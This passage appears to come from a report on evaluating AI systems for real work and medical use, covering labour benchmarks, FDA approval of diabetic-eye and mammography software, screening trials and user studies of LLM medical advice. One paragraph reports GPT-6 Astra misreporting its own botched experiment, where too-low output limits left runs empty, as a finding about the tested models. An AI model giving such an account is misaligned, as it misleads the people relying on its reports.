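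Human evaluators' judgments also need checking. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. At an acceptance rate of 41.3%, evaluators have many more close decisions to make than they did in 2025.

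### Partial credit

Unlike most exams, the Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a nearly finished project. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used partial credit when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That is above the 60% mark that medical AI researchers took from the licensing exam. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it.

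Averages like this can hide a fatal mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Its report could have met every requirement for layout and clear writing even though the conclusion was wrong.

A system can meet most individual requirements and still finish few jobs, because a finished job must meet all of its requirements. If a job has ten requirements and a system meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 60% of the time. At 65% each, it will meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. These figures are only a rough guide, since real requirements vary in difficulty and tend to fail together.

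The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities, and none met the standard for employees. This is consistent with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on freelance projects, which come with a complete brief and all the necessary files. Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather context and pick up the organisation's style from examples. Mazeika and colleagues had to leave out projects that involve talking to a client or working in a team, so even a perfect score on their index would not show that an agent could do such projects.

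Epoch's average also understates progress because Hong and colleagues dropped a simple charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. It decided this task by task, based on whether its staff would accept the charts, without waiting for the overall score to reach a threshold.

### Work that someone can check and redo

A client who can recognise bad work and have it redone does not need an agent that usually succeeds. Suppose that the client tries an AI agent first, checks the result, and hires a freelancer if it is not good enough. Ignoring the delay, this saves money when

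success rate > (cost of the attempt + cost of the check) ÷ cost of the freelancer

If an attempt costs $50 and a check costs $20, the agent must succeed 35% of the time to break even on a $200 project, the median price in the Remote Labor Index, and 11% of the time on a $633 project, the average price. Manus's success rate of 2.5% was below both thresholds. Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3% is above them, provided it succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects. If an attempt costs $150, the required rates rise to 85% and 27%.

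The calculation holds only if the check catches every failure. If an agent succeeds 41.3% of the time and the client mistakenly accepts one in ten of its failures, about one in eight accepted projects will be bad. A client who accepts a bad logo may be embarrassed for a week and have to pay for another.

Litigation has an additional check, because the other side has every reason to look for mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the airline's lawyers could not find several decisions that their opponents had cited, because ChatGPT had invented them. But no opponent is looking for mistakes when a lawyer drafts a will or a contract, so a bad clause may go unnoticed until a dispute years later, when the parties can no longer agree on a new one. Software mistakes also vary in how easily they can be fixed. A team can quickly undo a faulty change to a website but cannot recover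 data that the change has leaked.

Nurses on the out-of-hours triage line soon discover a false alarm when they phone the patient, but the service may never learn of a missed case. Even if a nurse catches it later, a stroke patient may have lost hours of treatment time that can't be recovered. A success rate that makes commercial sense for freelance work therefore doesn't show what rate would be safe for triage.

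## What medical device regulation shows about fixed thresholds

Medical regulators have been deciding since the 1990s which error rates are tolerable in diagnostic software. Some products they approved have been in use long enough to show how good those decisions were.

### A fixed mark that mostly worked

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of US patients have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend. The company IDx designed its software, IDx-DR, so that primary care staff could screen these patients during an ordinary visit. A staff member photographs both eyes. If the software detects more than mild disease, the doctor refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient returns for another test in a year. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, making it the first diagnostic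 AI in any field of medicine to work without a clinician checking the images.

The trial behind the decision tested the whole procedure in the setting where it would be used. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that ten primary care sites enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of eye disease. The staff who took the photographs had never done so before and received four hours of training. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to the software and the results until the trial ended.

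The reference grades were also independent. Certified photographers took wider images of the same eyes with a different camera. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those images by majority vote, without seeing the software's results.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Performance threshold | 85% | 82.5% |
| Observed result | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
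| Lower end of the interval | 81.1% | 86.5% |

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and IDx-DR scored above both. The whole confidence interval for specificity was above the threshold, but the interval for sensitivity extended below 85%. For sensitivity, the statistical test was only for whether the true figure exceeded 75%. A system with a true sensitivity of 80% would have had about a one in three chance of passing that test.

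IDx-DR would have failed if the whole confidence interval had to be above 85%, as it would for the triage assistant on the out-of-hours line. By the formula used for that assistant, a system with a true sensitivity of 87.4% needs about 2,200 people with the disease for a 90% chance of passing, which is about 11 times the 198 in the IDx-DR trial.

The lenient test is easier to defend given the care these patients were getting. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the retina through a lens caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. If half of patients attend their examination and the specialist catches 73% of cases, specialists find about 37 of every 100 people with the disease. Software with a sensitivity of 75% would find as many if staff photographed half of the patients.

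Most of the 25 people IDx-DR missed had less advanced disease. It caught 37 of the 38 people whose retinal photographs showed a threat to their sight. The FDA also reasoned that the disease progresses slowly, so later screenings give further chances to find it. But repeating the test the next day would probably repeat the mistake, because when staff photographed 24 people ten times each, 23 of them got the same result every time. The safeguard therefore depends on the patient coming back and on the disease being easier to see by then.

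### Photographs that the software could not read

Of the 852 people with a grade from the reading centre, 33 got no result from the device because their photographs were too poor, and 10 of those 33 had the disease. Sensitivity falls to 83%, below the threshold, if those 10 count as misses, and is 88% if they count as caught. Under the device's label, clinics should retest patients without a result or refer them at once, so 88% is the right figure wherever staff do so.

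Another 40 people had no grade from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues tested the worst case by assuming the software was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity was then 80.7%, with a confidence interval starting at 76.7%, so the trial would still have ruled out a sensitivity of 75%.

A laboratory score would have been a poor substitute for this trial. An almost identical version of the system had shown 97% sensitivity on a set of stored images. Sensitivity was lower in the trial partly because the clinics' photographers were less experienced and partly because the grading standard was stricter. The Wisconsin readers saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software did, whereas the laboratory graders had used the same images as the software. The review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a Dutch study in which the system's sensitivity also varied with the grading standard,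 from 79% to 91%.

The FDA attached conditions that kept the approved use close to what the trial had tested. The label limits use to one camera model and to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The company must train operators, show that trained operators can take adequate photographs, and follow a protocol for deciding which software changes need a new submission.

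### The same software in a German hospital

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg. It produced a result for only 555 of them (63.4%), compared with 96.1% in the US trial. Staff could not photograph 92 patients, and the software rejected the photographs of another 228.

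The German team did not use drops to widen patients' pupils or retake photographs that the software had rejected. The US protocol allowed both. In the US study, 64.7% of participants had adequate photographs at the first attempt, close to the German figure, and retakes and drops accounted for the rest of the US total. The two studies had different patients, so the similarity may be partly chance. But the software's tolerance for poor photographs probably explains much less of the gap than the decision not to allow a second attempt. Among patients with pupils under 3 mm, only 32% received a result.

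Results also depended on the operator. One nurse failed to get an image from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%. A medical student's share of unreadable photographs fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. A hospital that trains its staff once and then screens only occasionally should expect some decline in image quality.

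When IDx-DR gave a result, it erred towards caution, rating the disease as more severe than the hospital's ophthalmologists did in 41.0% of patients and as less severe in 4.8%. Some of these apparent overestimates may have been correct, because eye examinations miss disease. But that is unlikely to be the main explanation, because specialists who graded the same photographs also tended to rate the disease as less severe than the software did.

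Accuracy among readable cases is a poor measure of how much work the system saves. The software found more than mild disease in 152 patients and gave no verdict for 320. If the hospital had relied on IDx-DR and referred both groups, 54% of its patients would still have needed an eye specialist. Many of these inpatients already had eye disease and would have been outside the US label, so the figure does not apply to ordinary primary care. But it does show that a clinic should ask what share of its own patients will get an answer, as well as asking for sensitivity and specificity.

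Patients also have to act on the result. The meta-analysis *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes a US cohort in which 35.5% of patients in the IDx-DR group had follow-up within three months, compared with 12% in the comparison group. That is a large improvement, but nearly two-thirds of the IDx-DR group still had no follow-up in that time.

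### Mammography software that marked cancers without improving screening

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist reviews the marks and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The FDA approved the first CAD product for mammography, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in June 1998. Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* lists the decision as a premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route to market.

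According to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, an FDA medical officer told the agency's advisers that R2's ImageChecker could flag 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms than were then being identified. *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000) reports a later, larger study with more than 1,000 proven cancers from a pool of nearly 300,000 mammograms. Studies like these can establish that the software marks cancers, but not what radiologists will do when nearly every mark they see is false.

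Suppose that 5 of 1,000 women have cancer and that a radiologist working alone finds four of the cancers. Suppose also that the software marks all five but puts two false marks on each woman's images. Only the mark on the fifth cancer could help, and it is mixed in with 2,000 false ones. To benefit from it, the radiologist has to take the marks seriously, which will also lead to more healthy women being called back.

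Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied computer-aided detection (CAD) in practice, using 429,345 mammograms from 43 US centres between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the centres adopted CAD during that time. NEJM Clinician reports that their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women. The share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* adds that biopsies rose by 19.7%, while the cancer detection rate did not change.

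The first study had only seven centres using CAD, and their radiologists were still getting used to the software. A follow-up covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which had used CAD for an average of more than two years. Recalls rose only from 8.4% to 8.9%, according to NEJM Clinician, so the first study probably overstated the long-run harm. Sensitivity still did not improve. A third comparison, of about 626,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, also found no benefit, at a time when the United States was spending more than $400 million a year on CAD.

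By then most US screening centres were using computer-aided detection. MDedge's *Computer aided detection cut mammogram accuracy* reports that Fenton and colleagues attributed its rapid spread partly to FDA approval and to payment by Medicare and private insurers. The FDA had decided a narrow question about the software, but hospitals and insurers treated its approval as settling the broader question of whether to use the software.

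A stricter pass mark would not have prevented this, because the test left out the radiologists' response.

### Testing a change in who reads the images

Software that doesn't help a radiologist reading alone can still be useful as a replacement for a second radiologist. In Europe, two radiologists commonly read each mammogram. A British trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), tested whether one reader using computer-aided detection (CAD) could match two readers, and found almost the same number of cancers either way. CAD took the place of a costly second reader in this trial, whereas in the United States it was added to a single reader.

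MASAI, a Swedish trial, applied the same idea to modern AI. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to a system in which AI scored each mammogram first. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the images and two read those with the highest scores, with the AI's marks to help them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, with false alarms at 1.5% in both groups.

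In the complete trial, AI support increased the number of cancers detected by 29% (6.4 versus 5.0 per 1,000) and reduced reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Detecting more cancers is not necessarily better, since some of them might never have harmed the women. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are found after a screening that did not detect them, either between rounds or within two years of the last round.

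*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading without AI, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, or about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. AI support passed as no worse than double reading because the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%. The data also do not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes a ratio of 1, meaning no difference.

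Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and that difference was statistically significant. But sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it goes up whenever screening finds more, whether or not fewer appear later. With 6.4 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 and no change in interval cancers, it would have reached

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) = 78%.

About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from additional detection. The benefit of that detection depends on how many of the extra cancers were dangerous. In the European position paper, an expert panel considers the benefit real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89, though the trial was not designed to test that difference.

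MASAI's evidence is much better than what the FDA had for CAD in 1998, but it comes from one national programme. England began its own trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Keeping the minimum and moving the cut-off

Software of this kind often produces a score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which it flags an image. This cut-off is separate from the pass mark, which sets how accurate the flags must be. IDx-DR could keep one locked cut-off because its label also fixed the camera and the type of patient, but many other products run on whatever equipment a clinic owns.

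In tuberculosis screening, for example, the World Health Organization sets minimum accuracy for tests that decide who needs a laboratory test for the disease, but it advises programmes to choose the cut-off for chest X-ray software locally. X-ray machines and patients' lungs vary from place to place. Scars from an old infection, which can look like active disease, are far more common in some places than in others.

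Suppose two programmes each screen 1,000 people, 10 of whom have tuberculosis, with the same software and cut-off. The software catches nine of the ten cases in both programmes. The first programme screens young factory workers, among whom the software's specificity is 85%, so it flags about 158 people. The second screens older people, many of whom have scarred lungs. Specificity there is 60%, and the software flags 405 people. If the second programme can afford only 200 laboratory tests, it will have to raise the cut-off and accept more missed cases, or find the money for more tests.

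To choose a cut-off, a programme can run the software on a sample of local people and give all of them the laboratory test, including those with low scores. It should then check the cut-off on a fresh sample, because a cut-off will look better on the data used to choose it. The minimum accuracy should stay the same throughout. If no cut-off meets the minimum for both sensitivity and specificity, the software is unsuitable for that programme.

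An update can move the right cut-off as well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial mammography model on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its highest score, 10, to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers the figures were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A hospital that sends every image with a score of 10 to a second radiologist would therefore send a different set of images after the update under the same written rule.

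### Clearance by similarity to an older device

Most AI devices reach the US market without a trial like IDx-DR's. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and those in the highest class need premarket approval, which requires extensive clinical evidence. A company with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route, as IDx did. The FDA then writes rules, called special controls, for all devices of that kind. Later products can use the 510(k) route if their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, called the predicate. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) describe this in *FDA Oversight* as the most common and least burdensome route, and one that often requires no clinical trial. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices across all routes.

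A chain of such comparisons can lower standards gradually. If each new product may be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity could fall from 87% to 77% over five generations without anyone approving a drop that large. A fixed minimum would prevent this, but the special controls for retinal software don't set one. They require companies to report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and the 85% threshold applied only to IDx's trial.

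The controls do require clinical data from the conditions in which people will use the device, so showing equivalence can involve more than paperwork. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of one later product, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. Several of these researchers work for the product's maker.

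In 2020, the FDA moved mammography CAD from the highest risk class to the middle one, which put it on the lighter review route. The order, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (Federal Register, 2020), requires new products to show that they improve the performance of the people who read the images, which is closer to what matters than counting marks. One commenter wanted companies to collect data after their products went on sale. In its published replies to comments, the FDA declined because it had received no reports of problems with these devices in ten years and had classified only one recall, of a product that a company had distributed without approval.

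During those ten years, researchers published evidence that CAD did not improve screening. Both findings can be true because problem reports and recalls are a way of finding faults in particular devices. When a radiologist calls back a healthy woman because of a false mark, the software has worked as designed, and nobody files a report. A clean record is therefore reassuring about malfunctions but provides little evidence of whether a device helps.

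A 2025 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* linked early recalls of AI devices to a lack of reported clinical validation. The link is plausible because a clinical study can help a company find faults before its customers do. But it may also arise because companies that skip clinical studies are less careful in other respects, or because some kinds of device are both harder to test and more likely to fail.

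### What a trial for every device would cost

There is a good case for the lighter route when a new product differs from its predicate in ways that a cheaper test can measure. IDx-DR itself took this route when the FDA cleared version 2.3 as substantially equivalent to an earlier device.

Repeating the 900-patient trial for every new version would have kept clinics on older software for longer, with little benefit if the update barely changed the results on stored photographs. The FDA can also agree to some changes in advance through change control plans.

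Heavy requirements can also push products out of regulation. Sandalow and colleagues report that some developers have abandoned promising tools because of the cost and complexity of authorisation. Others avoid medical claims and sell their products for general wellness. The FDA typically does not review such products, and buyers may not realise this. Requiring a trial of every device could therefore leave more patients using software that no regulator has examined. The FDA's capacity is also limited, and it had about 15% fewer staff in September 2025 than in 2023.

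The argument is weaker when nobody has shown that the predicate device helps patients. A new mammography program that matched the CAD software of 1998 would also have failed to improve screening. Before a hospital relies on a 510(k) clearance, it should find out which device the product was compared with and what evidence shows that device helped patients. If the only evidence is a count of the marks the software made on stored images, the hospital still has to find out how its own staff will respond to those marks.

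## Testing users together with the system

No test of computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography alone could have revealed that it would fail to improve screening, because the outcome depended on how radiologists responded to its marks. With any system that advises a person, the result likewise depends on what the user tells the system, what it replies and what the user then does, so evaluators need a user study that tests the user and the system together.

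### A trial with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant worked through one or two of ten everyday medical scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until all three agreed on the right course of action, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

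The researchers randomly assigned participants either to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the NHS's.

When tested alone with the full scenario, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same LLMs named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users, which corresponds to rates of about 47% and 33%. The groups did not differ detectably in how often they chose the right course of action.

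The drop from 95% to 34% partly reflects the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition on it matched the doctors' list, which favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The course of action matters more for a service that has to get patients to the right place. Accuracy on that measure fell by about 12 points, and the LLMs alone were already wrong in more than four cases out of ten. Even so, access to an LLM did not improve on a search engine by either measure.

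Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that the user began with incomplete information in 16 of them and added more later in only seven of those 16. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so users did little better than picking at random from the LLM's suggestions.

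The LLMs were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, GPT-4o suggested that the other, who had described a "terrible headache", had a migraine and should rest in a dark room.

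### What exam questions and simulated patients missed

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a test without users would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, and the LLMs mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. But these scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the same LLM on the same condition. In several cases, an LLM scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

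Some of that mismatch is noise. Only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered subarachnoid haemorrhage, so one wrong answer could move a score by 10 to 17 points. But the exam score was higher than the users' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of LLM and scenario, and noise would not produce such a one-sided gap.

Simulated patients did not predict the human participants' results either. The researchers instructed an LLM to play a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult the same three LLMs in 300 conversations. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, much more often than the participants did. Its choices also varied too little between runs. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and LLM, it chose the right course of action in all ten runs or in none. How well it did in a scenario was only weakly related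 to how often people chose the right course of action there, and unrelated to how often they named a relevant condition.

Those relationships are uncertain because there were only ten scenarios per LLM. A simulator can still find gross faults cheaply before a study begins, but these results don't justify using one instead of people.

### How much of the loss a better benchmark could remove

The reanalysis by Raman and colleagues, which attributed about half of this loss to the test and half to what users did with the answers, dropped the benchmark's assumptions one at a time:

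| Who writes, and who decides | Relevant condition named | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written case in one message, LLM decides | 95% | |
| Lay person's single message, LLM decides | 83% | 12 points |
| Lay person's conversation, LLM decides | 64% | 19 points |
| Lay person's conversation, lay person decides | 34% | 30 points |

The middle two rows show losses from task assumptions, which a more realistic benchmark could remove. The last row shows the loss from assuming that people act on the LLM's output. This is an outcome assumption, which only a study of users can test.

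The number of points lost at each step depends on the order of the steps. For example, the LLMs might have scored 90% in conversation with someone who used the doctors' wording. In that case, analysts who switched to conversation first would have attributed 5 points to conversation and 26 to lay wording, instead of 19 and 12. The total would still be 31 points, but a developer would draw a different conclusion about what to fix. Raman and colleagues therefore advise treating an assumption as important only if dropping it lowers the score a lot in several different orderings of the steps.

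The split between 31 and 30 points is no more certain. Users might have chosen better from the LLM's suggestions if it had had all the facts, so some of the loss at the user's decision may have begun with the incomplete messages. Bean and colleagues themselves counted a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the LLM, which is higher than the 64% figure. Using their count would move about five points of the loss from the conversation to the user's decision.

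A service can sometimes change the procedure so that an outcome assumption holds. On the out-of-hours line, a nurse phones every patient the assistant flags, so the patient does not have to interpret its advice. The service still has to test the assistant on messages as patients write them, and it now also has to study how the nurse uses the assistant.

### Doctors with an LLM

Even doctors, who know which facts matter and can judge an answer, may gain little from using an LLM that outperforms them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median diagnostic reasoning scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors working without it.

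Later trials are more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about treatment and care but made them slower. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved doctors' performance, whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. Doctors with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in either trial. Meta-analyses from 2026 find that LLMs help doctors on average on several measures of diagnosis, but the effects vary widely and the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

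Wu and colleagues tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4, in a trial that accompanied their NOHARM benchmark. Each of 101 US generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans modestly, but they still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Some physicians never used the AI, and those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges with it and often left out its good recommendations. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the plans would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4's.

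The scoring probably exaggerates this gap. The automated grader counted anything the plan did not state as an omission, which favours an LLM that writes out every step. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may take for granted.

Even if the AI alone scores higher, a hospital has reasons to involve a doctor. These trials supplied the facts as finished text, whereas on a ward somebody has to question and examine the patient first. Doctors also catch some errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical LLM. They usually identified these, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. If a doctor and an AI together beat current care, the combination is worth having even if it scores below the AI alone. The gap between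 those two scores indicates how much a better design might gain.

The benefit also depends on how much the user already knows. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with an LLM ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that an LLM's suggestions helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. A vendor's study with students or junior doctors is therefore poor evidence that a system will help a department of consultants.

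### When the advice is wrong

A good average score can hide cases in which the system led users to abandon a right answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked for such cases among 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions and could revise their answers after seeing those of CORA, an LLM system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

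The published counts also allow a breakdown by whether CORA was right:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians correct before | Physicians correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so once again the aided doctors did somewhat worse than the system alone. Correct advice raised the doctors' accuracy by 16 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 18. At those rates, a system that was right only 55% of the time would still slightly improve their average accuracy, provided they trusted it as much as they trusted CORA. A very unreliable system could therefore pass a rule based only on average accuracy.

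Doctors were more willing to change their answers, both to right ones and to wrong ones, when they saw a supporting citation. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who saw no supporting citation kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought a citation supported CORA. Trusting supported answers is sensible, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66% of the others, but it can mislead doctors when a source only seems to back the answer. The case counts are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

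A trial can measure over-reliance more directly by planting errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training could consult GPT-4o on six cases, and about 70% did. Half of the physicians received advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors, and this group scored significantly lower. The newsletter AI-Rx reports scores of 73.3% for this group and 84.9% for the other, with errors in three of the six cases. If the errors didn't affect the other three cases, the group's score on the cases with errors was about 23 points lower.

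Experience only partly protects users from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Explanations don't reliably protect users either. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy even when it came with visual explanations.

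### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three LLMs they tested are now far behind the best. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so the 34% figure may well be too low for current products.

Better medical knowledge alone could not have helped users identify conditions much more often. When the LLMs had all the facts, they already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, leaving at most five percentage points to gain. They had more room to improve on the course of action, where they scored 56%. Any other gains would have to come from the LLMs asking better questions and giving clearer answers.

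There is good evidence that AI systems diagnose more accurately when they ask better questions. In the Google study *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of an AI agent. One let the user guide the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four gathered more information through follow-up questions. Those four were on average 27.6% more accurate, measured by how often the right diagnosis was among their top five. But only 1,228 participants (9%) reported a clinician's diagnosis to compare with. The study also scored the agent's list of diagnoses, so it is evidence about accuracy lost during the conversation, not about what users decided.

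Many current models still don't question patients before giving advice unless instructed to. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted patients in July 2026. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. With a short instruction to ask questions first, none of the first replies did this. But one patient who suspected food poisoning was a diabetic who had skipped an insulin injection, and even with the instruction, only one of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or medication.

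Another Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), compared an ordinary chatbot with agents that helped people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, and their users more often felt prepared. Neither result shows that users made better decisions. How users feel may be a poor guide, since some people in Bean and colleagues' trial justified their choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

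A developer could test its own product with users fairly cheaply. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected all their data in under eight weeks.

### Designing a user study

The out-of-hours line needs to know how its nurses will respond to the assistant's flags. At 95% sensitivity, the assistant flags 1,900 emergencies a year, 40 more than the nurses now pick out themselves. That advantage would disappear if the nurses wrongly reassured about 2% more of the emergencies it flags than of those they pick out. This could easily happen, because five out of six flags will be false alarms.

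The service should recruit the nurses who staff the line, including those on night shifts and those who dislike the idea, because volunteers are likely to be keener and more attentive. It should also count everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they use the assistant. In Wu and colleagues' trial, physicians who chose to use AI did much better than those who didn't, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

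The control group should work as nurses do now. Testing each nurse before and after seeing the assistant's output requires fewer nurses, but some of the improvement may then come from looking at the case twice. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* acknowledges a similar weakness, since its 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on the same day. A study can avoid this problem, and still need fewer nurses than one with separate groups, if each nurse works on some cases with the assistant and different cases without it, in varying order.

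Comparisons between separate groups need many people. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) calculated that 35 physicians per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point difference if individual scores had a standard deviation of 24 points. By the same formula, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 360 physicians per group.

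Actors can then phone in as patients, following scenarios adapted from past cases with known outcomes. As in Bean and colleagues' scenarios, each script should include irrelevant details, so the nurse has to find the facts that matter. About one in six of the flagged callers should have an emergency, as in real use. If half of them did, the nurses would learn to take every flag seriously, and the study would not show the effect of frequent false alarms.

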